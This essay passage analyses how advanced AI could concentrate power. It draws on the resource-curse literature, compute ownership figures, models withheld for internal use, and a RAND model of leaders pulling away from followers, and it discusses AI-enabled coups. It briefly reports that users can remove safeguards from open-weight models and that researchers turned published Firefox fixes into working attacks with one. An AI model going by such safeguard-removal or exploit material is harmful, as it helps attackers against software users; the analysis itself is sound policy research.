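Christiano argued that owners depend on others too, because almost all they have is legal title and the expectation that the authorities will enforce it. If economic importance decided who held power, he said, one would expect workers to have taken over the factories long ago. dr_s replied that workers take a greater risk than owners with loyal machines would. Workers who attempt a revolution today have to coordinate with a great many people and may die for an uncertain gain, while such owners would face little danger and could get most of what they wanted through lobbying.

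Christiano's point about owners still holds. Once machines do all the work, owners are no more productive than anyone else, and the value of their shares depends on courts and police enforcing their claims. If workers lost their bargaining power, power would therefore go to whoever controlled the machines that enforced the rules, which might be an elected government rather than the owners. The reply about risk assumes that owners already have loyal machines, but Christiano thought the federal government would step in if Elon Musk started building thousands of automated tanks.

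The argument from mutual need still holds in a narrower form. Christiano relies on a state that can tax by force, and for now that force consists of people. Another commenter warned that an AI army "doesn't snitch", so generals or a head of state could seize power with forces that an earlier government had automated carelessly. Christiano had already listed easier coups among his concerns, but he added that AI could make it easier to ensure that armies follow the law, because machines can reliably do what their designers intended. Any protection this gives voters depends on the designers making the machines obey lawful institutions rather than a single commander.

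Neither of them shows how long institutions can last on inertia. Christiano's example of kings shows that formal power can persist without any obvious reason for it, but kings were also useful because they settled disputes between powerful lords, and removing one could start a civil war. Voters could remain useful in a similar way if rival companies, agencies and generals would rather accept an election result than fight each other, but that protection would fail once one of these rivals was confident of winning.

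## States that do not depend on their people's work

No government has yet managed without its people's work, but some oil producers come fairly close. A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing what its people earn. Political scientists have studied such states for about fifty years. Their findings bear on what happens to people's rights when rulers need them less, a question that dr_s and Christiano could only argue about in the abstract.

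### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why powerful organisations treat ordinary people well. People bring in money, as taxes for a state or profits for a company, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.

Most rich states tax a wide range of economic activity, so they collect more when their citizens become more productive. This gives them a financial reason to build schools and roads, keep the courts reliable and support people who take risks. Citizens who benefit are also better able to make demands. Companies behave similarly when they need scarce skills, which is why firms in Silicon Valley have offered their engineers free meals and laundry.

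AI could supply the money instead. Companies would buy machine work rather than hire people, and governments would tax the companies that developed or used AI. Spending on people would then bring governments little revenue. Drago and Laine argue that a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, even if some parents will always want human teachers. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others. A basic income would also be hard to fund, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily might fall behind its rivals.

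Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, the schooling raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000, and the government taxes that increase at 30%. It gets back $150,000, a gain of $50,000. If competition from machines cut the increase in earnings to $100,000, the government would get back $30,000 and lose $70,000. A government interested only in revenue would then stop paying for the schooling.

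Unlike AI, a new oilfield doesn't directly change what an educated citizen can earn. The school would still bring in $150,000, and a greedy ruler would want that as well as the oil money. If oil states neglect schools, there must be another reason. Rulers with plenty of money may not bother to collect more, or they may fear that educated people will organise against them. AI would reduce the return on schooling itself, so the argument is stronger for AI than for oil, but oil states can't fully test it. The return might not vanish, though. In Restrepo's model, wages need not fall even as labour's share of income falls towards zero, so schooling that raised wages could still pay for itself.

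Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If other revenue stayed the same, company taxes would have to grow 3.3-fold to reach the Norwegian share and 23-fold to reach the Saudi one. But the share alone is a poor guide to how people live. Norway and Congo have similar shares, yet Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

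Two dictatorships with similar resource income can spend it very differently, as shown by an example Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle controlled the money, deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

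Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that autocrats with advanced AI would face such threats, because surveillance and drones could make an uprising hopeless. If Oman's people did well mainly because their ruler feared revolt, their example is less reassuring about how such autocrats would treat their people.

### What oil does to democracy

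Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces research on states that do not depend on their people's work to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government living on payments from abroad could expand without taxing its citizens, and could afford to bribe or coerce its critics. Later writers reversed an old slogan to describe this as "no representation without taxation".

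In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published the first statistical comparison of oil exports and democracy across countries. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he tested whether oil exports as a share of GDP predicted a state's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. After adjusting for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score, he found that oil exports at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 were associated with a score about 1.5 points lower.

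Ross estimated that oil did more damage in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if that income was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the idea that rulers respond to whether their income depends on people's work, since farming employs far more people than oil and is a less easy source of money for the state. However, low taxation, the channel closest to Drago and Laine's argument, seemed to account for only about a sixth of the oil effect.

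Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. When Ross allowed for permanent differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he acknowledged in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 onward. They also worried that dictatorship might cause dependence on oil, since a dictatorship that drives out other industries will be left depending on it.

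Haber and Menaldo compared each of 53 countries that relied on natural resources with its own past. Only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen tended to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider analysis of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo using the same data, objecting that they had no control group. Oil producers did become more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved further and faster, so oil may still have slowed the producers' progress.

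They also objected that oil could hardly have kept many dictators in power before the 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. In poorer countries, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Nationalisations then transferred that profit to governments, whose share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study they cite. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

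The average effect is still fairly small. Andersen and Ross estimated that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, if oil's effect is assumed to have changed in 1980. If the change is dated to 1984, the estimate is 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, where oil seems to have no effect. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

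In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark distinguished the effect of resource income on autocracies from its effect on democracies. Using data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, they estimated each country's chance of being a democracy from its resource income and form of government the year before. In an autocracy about as dependent on resources as Egypt, doubling that dependence reduced the chance of democracy a year later by 24%, for example from 5% to 3.8%. Lasting increases had larger effects because the yearly reductions accumulated. The study found no appreciable effect on the survival of existing democracies.

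Researchers still disagree about whether the curse exists. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of political freedom. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last. But Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied by region and institutions.

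The evidence is more consistent that oil protects rulers who are already autocrats. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) estimates that a giant oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50%. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in which oil discoveries protected them only where democracy was weak. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) narrows his original claim to the one that has held up best in the dispute, that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

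### Norway, Botswana and Venezuela

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, sound courts and a critical press. It put much of the money into a public fund, which Drago and Laine value at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline of spending only about what the fund is expected to earn, so no prime minister can use it as they please.

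Botswana is a harder case for the theory, because it was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. Prospectors found diamonds the following year. By then Botswana had an elected government and an older custom of public assemblies in which people could criticise their chiefs. Its first president, Seretse Khama, gave mineral rights to the nation rather than to local chiefdoms, including his own. The country has held regular elections since, but the same party won all of them until 2024, when it lost during a slump in diamond sales. Botswana's institutions protected democracy, though diamond money may well have helped the party stay in office.

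Both countries already had institutions that could hold leaders to account when the revenue arrived. Wiens and colleagues argue that this order matters because voters and courts can then control how a government spends the money. Drago and Laine report supporting evidence from a broader comparison by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

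Venezuela shows that elections and established institutions may not be enough to stop a president from taking control of oil revenue. The country became a democracy in 1958, and oil money helped keep competing parties satisfied for decades. But Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, brought the national oil company under his direct control after a strike and used its income to fund programmes outside the normal budget. His successor kept power after democracy had broken down and the economy had collapsed.

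### When rulers needed more people

If rulers treat people worse when they need their work less, they should treat them better when they need it more. The classic case, Europe after the Black Death, fits this only partly. The plague killed between a third and half of the population from 1347 to 1351, which made labour scarce. English workers demanded higher pay. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but landlords outbid one another for workers, and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, however, landlords tied peasants to the land over the following centuries and forced them to do more unpaid work.

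The economist Evsey Domar's explanation, published in 1970, was that scarce labour makes free workers expensive, which gives landlords more reason to use force. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that villages in western Europe were better organised to resist their lords than those in the east. Being needed therefore helped people only where they could refuse or leave. This history is a small reason for comfort about AI, because a ruler with machines would have less reason to enslave people. The ruler would also have less reason to pay them well, so neglect would be a greater danger than forced labour.

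People also gained rights by threatening revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, because their other promises were not credible. Suppose the poor can organise a serious revolt only one year in ten. The rich can promise them help every year, but have little reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Having the vote lets the poor defend their gains in the other nine years. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1832 electoral reform, reportedly said that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The elite conceded no more than it thought necessary, and most working men still could not vote after the reform.

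von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracy arose and asks how advanced AI would change the causes. The review cites the argument about revolution but doubts that fear was the main cause, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not especially likely to be democracies. This is a weak test. Crowds and strikes can frighten a government without guns, and a government's fear in 1832 may have little to do with gun ownership today. The review also leaves out most revolutions and concentrates on changes that leaders themselves began, which makes calculation by elites look more important.

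Von Knebel gives more weight to armies. Offering citizens political rights made it easier for leaders to recruit them in large numbers, and most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. Drago and Laine mention an older parallel. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons. Iron made it possible to arm large infantry armies, and power spread more widely.

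Mass armies also led countries to tax the rich more. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage followed tax rates in 20 countries over about two centuries in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), and found that taxes on the rich rose most steeply when countries mobilised large armies, especially in the First World War. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage think people accepted the argument that if poor men had to risk their lives, the rich should at least give up more of their money. Extending the vote did much less on its own to raise these rates.

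Most rich democracies have since managed with much smaller armies, which gives some evidence of what happens when states need fewer soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate has fallen from 70% in 1980 to 37% now. But established democracies did not take the vote away from the men they stopped conscripting. The right to vote seems to have been more durable than high tax rates, though these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

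### How AI would change the causes of democracy

Besides the need for soldiers, von Knebel identifies two conditions that helped democracy spread. Employers and governments needed educated workers, and the gap between rich and poor narrowed, so the rich had less to lose from elections. The review also lists advantages that helped democracies last, including economic growth, success in war and better use of information. AI could weaken all of these conditions and advantages. Automated weapons would reduce the need for soldiers, automated work would reduce the need for educated people, and income from compute could widen the gap between rich and poor.

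According to von Knebel, the advantage in using information is the most likely to disappear. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, but an autocrat with advanced AI might be able to. That is plausible as far as computing goes, but autocrats also get bad information because officials are afraid to report failure. A better computer would not help much if the figures were false, though sensors that bypassed the officials might.

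Some effects work in the other direction. If autonomous weapons became cheap enough for many groups to own, governments might again have to appease their citizens, although von Knebel points out that such wide ownership would itself be dangerous. Wars would still cost money, and taxpayers could demand a say in return. The paper reviews other research and does not estimate how much each cause contributed, so it cannot show whether democracy would survive the loss of one or two of them.

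### How far AI revenue resembles oil revenue

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil because both need a lot of capital to develop and can bring in large revenues with few workers. But some of the differences between AI and oil matter more for politics than these similarities.

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers needed for the income | Few | Few, once the systems are running |
| Control of the source | A few companies or the state | A few developers and their suppliers |
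| Customers | Mostly abroad for the main exporters | At home as well as abroad |
| Effect on citizens' other earnings | Mostly indirect | Competes directly with their work |
| Supply | Runs out | Can keep growing, though chips need replacing |
| Ability to leave the country | An oilfield can't move | A data centre can't easily move, but software and profits can |
| First recipient of the income | Mainly the state, since the 1970s | Mainly private companies |

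Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse, because AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers, and would not run out. Oil states have a reason to develop other industries before their oil income ends, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. In a group of 36 countries whose oil production had peaked, governments tended to become more accountable as production declined. Citizens of states that rely on AI may never get a similar opportunity to make their governments more accountable.

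Only the few countries that could tax the leading AI companies would face the temptations of a rentier state. Most countries have no leading AI developer. They would lose taxes on wages as machines replaced workers, while much of the profit went to companies abroad. Their governments would not be rich enough to ignore their citizens, and might not have enough money to help them.

Even those countries might not control the money. Oil states became powerful after they took over the profits of foreign companies. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the world would look more like the oil industry before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a resource curse. That is not very reassuring, since a country can escape the curse simply because someone else has taken the resource. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, Britain led a boycott, and two years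 later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister responsible.

Companies could also gain power over a state more subtly. Wiens and colleagues draw on the theory that rulers accepted parliaments because they needed revenue from people who could move or hide their wealth, and had to offer those people a say in government to get it. If AI companies became the main taxpayers and could easily move their profits, a government might have to bargain with them instead of with citizens.

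Ireland already has a mild version of this problem. Corporate tax supplied more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2022, and ten corporate groups paid over half of that amount. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, but its government had good reason to worry about what large companies would do if it upset them.

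### What this means for established democracies

The evidence from oil is fairly good reason to expect AI revenue to help existing autocrats if they control it. It is much weaker reason to expect established democracies to collapse. Wiens and colleagues found that oil had no appreciable effect on the survival of democracies in general, so Norway's survival as a democracy is not exceptional.

But their data contain no established democracy in the position that Drago and Laine fear. Norway's resource dependence, measured by resource income as a share of GDP, is fairly low, and all the countries in the most dependent group are autocracies. More than two-thirds of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its companies and public services still need workers. If AI did most of the work in a democracy, voters could lose more of their economic leverage than people in any oil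 state have.

Democratic survival is also a low standard. Wiens and colleagues count a country as either a democracy or not, so a government could spend less on its people and listen less to them without changing how the country is classified. Venezuela took years to become an autocracy and kept holding elections during that time. Von Knebel cites research that found only about a fifth of democracies avoid breaking down once they begin to slide towards autocracy. Economic development makes such a slide less likely to begin but offers no protection afterwards. Extra wealth from AI would therefore do little to help a democracy that had already lost control of how its government used the money.

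## How AI capability gathers in a few companies and states

A government with oil money still has to hire soldiers, engineers and officials. AI could do much of their work, so whoever controls the best systems may gain strategic capability, which is the ability to decide contests between firms, institutions or states through means that include research, cyber operations, military force, persuasion and large-scale production. Whether a few organisations can keep this capability to themselves depends on how much the best AI costs, who owns the chips, who may use the strongest models and how quickly others can copy them.

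### The cost of staying at the frontier

Developers have to spend heavily on research and training to build the most capable AI systems, and that cost is the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI has about a billion users, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training. If the split is the same in 2026, research and training will cost about $25 per user. A rival with 100 million users would have to spend about $250 per user to match that. The larger developer can charge less or do more research, and either will help it attract more users.

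Companies behind the leaders do have one advantage, which is that they can skip the leaders' failures if they find out which experiments worked. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The money for data centres comes largely from four companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they forecast $720–740 billion for the whole year, including $220 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this money goes on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

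Even these companies are straining their finances. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Further growth will depend more on borrowing, and lenders could lose confidence. That might slow concentration, but smaller rivals have less income from other businesses and would probably suffer first. The chips also age quickly. Google expects its servers to last six years, so a company that stopped buying them would lose its position much faster than the owner of an oilfield.

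### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (the same four and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate misses some owners, and it counts different chips as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which is only a rough guide to their performance in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. The others rely mainly on Nvidia, which gets about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

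OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. Renting allows a young company to reach the frontier without building data centres, which is one reason there are leading developers besides the five big owners. But the few companies that rent out the hardware could also raise a developer's rent or cut off its access, perhaps because a government told them to.

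Compute looks less concentrated if one counts who uses it. Epoch AI made these estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute used (median estimate) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
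| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The largest user of AI compute had less than three times as much as the fifth-largest, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI also found that the top developers together did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, though they might capture a much larger share within a few years. So far this is an oligopoly in which no single company dominates and rivals can still check one another.

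### Models that only some people may use

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic wanted them to secure their software before others got a similar model. Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no firms or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand it, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI soon restricted a cybersecurity model of its own. By late May, a handful of American firms had gained a two-month head start with the most capable model in existence. A later executive order gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

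The restrictions had a good reason, since publishing a strong hacking tool would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time. But one company and one government decided whose hospitals and banks would get protection first.

The companies also keep stronger models for themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and are struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

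A company that withholds a dangerous model protects the public from misuse but also concentrates capability, because only that company can use the model. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One proposal is for companies to keep the model and sell products built with it, for science or business. Customers would then get only the results the company chose to sell, and the company alone could use the model for other purposes.

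Commercial pressure discourages companies from delaying a model's release for long, because they have enormous bills and an unreleased model brings in no subscription revenue. This pressure would weaken if a model became more valuable to its developer for doing research than as a product.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated research could widen a leading company's advantage, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude already leads. How much it does so depends on whether rivals get the same help.

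Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and each doubles its research speed on reaching a certain level of capability. In the three months before the follower reaches that level, the leader makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace. Both then move equally fast, so the follower is still three months behind, but the gap between their systems has doubled. If research later reached four times its original speed, the same three months would amount to a year of progress at the old pace.

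Now suppose the leader keeps the new model to itself and the follower never finds an equivalent. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress and the follower 12, so the lead has grown from three months to fifteen. If the leader sells the model instead, the follower's researchers can use it too. Withholding models and automating research would therefore concentrate capability much more together than either would alone.

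Several things limit the loop. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and rivals are automating their own research. Experiments also need chips, so thinking about them faster is of limited use to a company that has to wait for hardware. Epoch AI argues that if the top developers came to use most of the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as total production, and that speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes because capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

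### Large projects with small staffs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. A project on that scale normally needs the continued cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI could remove that need. As in the earlier example of a coup, a plan that needs fewer people is more likely to go ahead even if many people would object to it.

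An AI agent running day and night works 4.2 times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week. If each agent did one person's job at a human pace and needed one H100 chip, about 31,000 chips could do the work of 130,000 people, roughly the staff of the Manhattan Project. That is less than 2% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, or 18% if each agent needed ten chips. Nobody knows how many chips each agent would need, and most of the Manhattan Project's staff built and ran industrial plants, work that would now require robots. But for a project consisting of software, analysis or persuasion, a small group with a large data centre may soon need few employees.

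History only partly supports the idea that a large workforce restrains its leaders. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. In 1945 seventy scientists petitioned for Japan to get a chance to surrender before the bomb was used, but neither the petition nor Rotblat's departure changed the outcome.

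Employees of technology companies have had more success. In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In that case, however, the staff overrode the body that was supposed to hold the chief executive to account. Employees had influence in both cases because the company could not quickly replace them.

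### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models competition between two blocs of countries with AGI to find out when a temporary lead fades and when it grows by itself. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their AI technology is, how widely their economies deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also include a gap in ordinary capital.

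Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change like this:

change in technology gap = learning × deployment gap − imitation × technology gap

change in deployment gap = uptake × technology gap − saturation × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap − erosion × hardware gap

Imitation is the rate at which the follower catches up by copying. Learning is what the leader gains from the data and experience of running AI at scale. Uptake is the extra use that better technology attracts. Saturation is the rate at which a lead in deployment shrinks as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts the old ones. Reinvestment turns higher income into more chips, and erosion reduces the leader's hardware advantage as the follower builds its own hardware.

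The gaps are logarithms, so adding them means multiplying the underlying ratios. If the leader's technology is twice as good and its AI gives it twice as much effective labour, its income is eventually four times the follower's. If investment is slow to respond, the ratio is only about 2.6 at first. In this model, slow investment delays a divergence but cannot prevent one when hardware is plentiful.

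With plentiful hardware, the leader pulls away if:

learning × uptake > imitation × saturation

Suppose imitation and saturation are both 0.2, meaning that each lead would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. If learning and uptake are both 0.1, the gaps eventually close at about 10% a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps eventually widen at about 10% a year, even though the follower copies just as fast.

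If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its advantage in hardware allows, the shortage holds deployment back. The leader then pulls away if:

learning × reinvestment > imitation × (erosion − reinvestment)

Sytsma's values for reinvestment correspond roughly to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure. At 10%, a wartime level, and with imitation and erosion both at 0.2, learning only has to exceed 0.2 for the hardware loop to sustain itself. The four big American companies now spend the equivalent of about 2.4% of US GDP. At that rate, learning would have to be about 1.5, and Sytsma considers only values up to 1. On these assumptions, present spending would be too low, but a few more years of growth like 2026's could change that.

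The leader can also pull away because its technology improves itself, as in the research loop described above. The value for imitation then effectively becomes negative, and the gap widens whatever the other values are.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. If the two start out equal, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. Self-improving technology was present in 96% of these extreme cases, and almost all of the remaining 4% came from reinvestment in hardware.

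These proportions are not probabilities. The simulations drew the rate at which the technology gap compounds evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50. That draw alone made divergence certain in about 62% of runs, because the rate was positive. The top of the range also looks much too high. Sytsma derives it from research suggesting that automation could make software progress about four times as fast, and assumes that half of this progress matters and that the leader keeps a quarter of the benefit. This gives the leader extra growth of about 0.5 a year in logarithms, but the model uses 0.5 as the rate at which the gap itself compounds. After ten years, a leader that starts 10% ahead would be about 160 times ahead with the extra growth, but about 1.4 million times ahead with the compounding gap.

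The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for estimating what is likely. Sytsma tested whether a package of restrictions on chips, supply chains and investment could stop a leader with five times the follower's income from widening the gap to 100-fold. At medium strength, the package worked in about two-thirds of the cases without self-improving technology, but in only 6% of those with it. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully. However, the follower would have to impose these restrictions on the leader, whereas today the leader restricts chips.

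The United States tightened those restrictions in November 2026 with a rule that limits Chinese companies' ability to run AI remotely on advanced chips they have not imported. In Sytsma's terms, the rule widens the hardware gap now. It also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which would speed up erosion later.

### Countries without frontier AI

Leicht thinks the 193 countries with no frontier developer have the most to fear. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can still vote for a government that can tax, regulate or shut down the companies responsible, but voters in Portugal or Japan have no such power over them. Developers also have reasons to favour American customers. They worry about misuse and about distillation, in which foreign rivals train on their models' answers, and demand for AI is outgrowing the supply of chips.

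Being a few months behind may matter little to a firm that uses AI to answer letters, but it matters much more in cyber defence or financial trading, where a system must match the opponent's to be good enough. Leicht argues that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound as models become able to do more valuable work.

The natural response, protecting a domestic AI industry, could make things worse. If a government makes its firms use inferior AI, their products become less competitive, and soon those firms need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later returned to world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries they were catching up with. Leicht doubts that ageing European economies could do the same. Their citizens might still live well by today's standards, but their countries would have little influence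 and little that the leading powers needed.

Leicht's argument depends on the assumptions that AI will keep advancing quickly and that American developers will reap most of the gains. Leicht also writes little about what middle-sized countries already control. No American company could build its planned data centres without Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory chips. American developers also need foreign customers to help pay their huge bills, at least for now. These assets give their owners something to bargain with over the next few years, though they would lose value if the United States learned to replace them, which AI might help it do. Countries with nothing comparable are in a weaker position, and for many of them the realistic alternative is a model they can download.

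### Open-weight models, prices and wide use

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

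How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months during the first part of 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Barry puts the delay in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to published questions. All these figures cover only closed models that outsiders can test, and the distance to the models inside Anthropic and OpenAI must be larger.

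Still, a rival a few months behind limits what the leaders can charge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that two Chinese models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

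Smaller models spread capability further. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. If that continues, an ordinary gaming computer will be able to run models about as good as today's best public ones by the end of 2027.

People with the same free model can still get very different amounts of work from it, because that also depends on how many copies they can run. A university with 1,000 chips and the best open model would have less than a thousandth of the computing capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Open weights therefore protect users well against losing access to AI, but only weakly against rivals who can run many more copies.

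A billion people can use ChatGPT, which makes many of them more capable as individuals, but they depend on a company that can change the price, the rules or the model. Their subscriptions also help the company pay for its next data centre.

Open release may not last. Leicht reports that Chinese firms seem to be abandoning it, and the new American rule could slow the developers who make the best open models. But Mozilla reports that a major American lab has returned to publishing weights and that Washington considered but rejected a ban on open models. The case for a ban will probably get stronger as the models improve. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the models' safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used an open model to turn security fixes that Firefox had published but not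 yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A government that wanted to prevent such attacks might have to accept more concentration of AI capability.

### How to tell whether concentration is rising

| Measure | Rising concentration | Falling concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by each developer | One pulls well ahead of the next few | More developers reach a similar size |
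| Delay before public release | Companies use their best models internally for longer | The delay shortens |
| Open-weight models | They fall further behind on private tests | They catch up on private tests |
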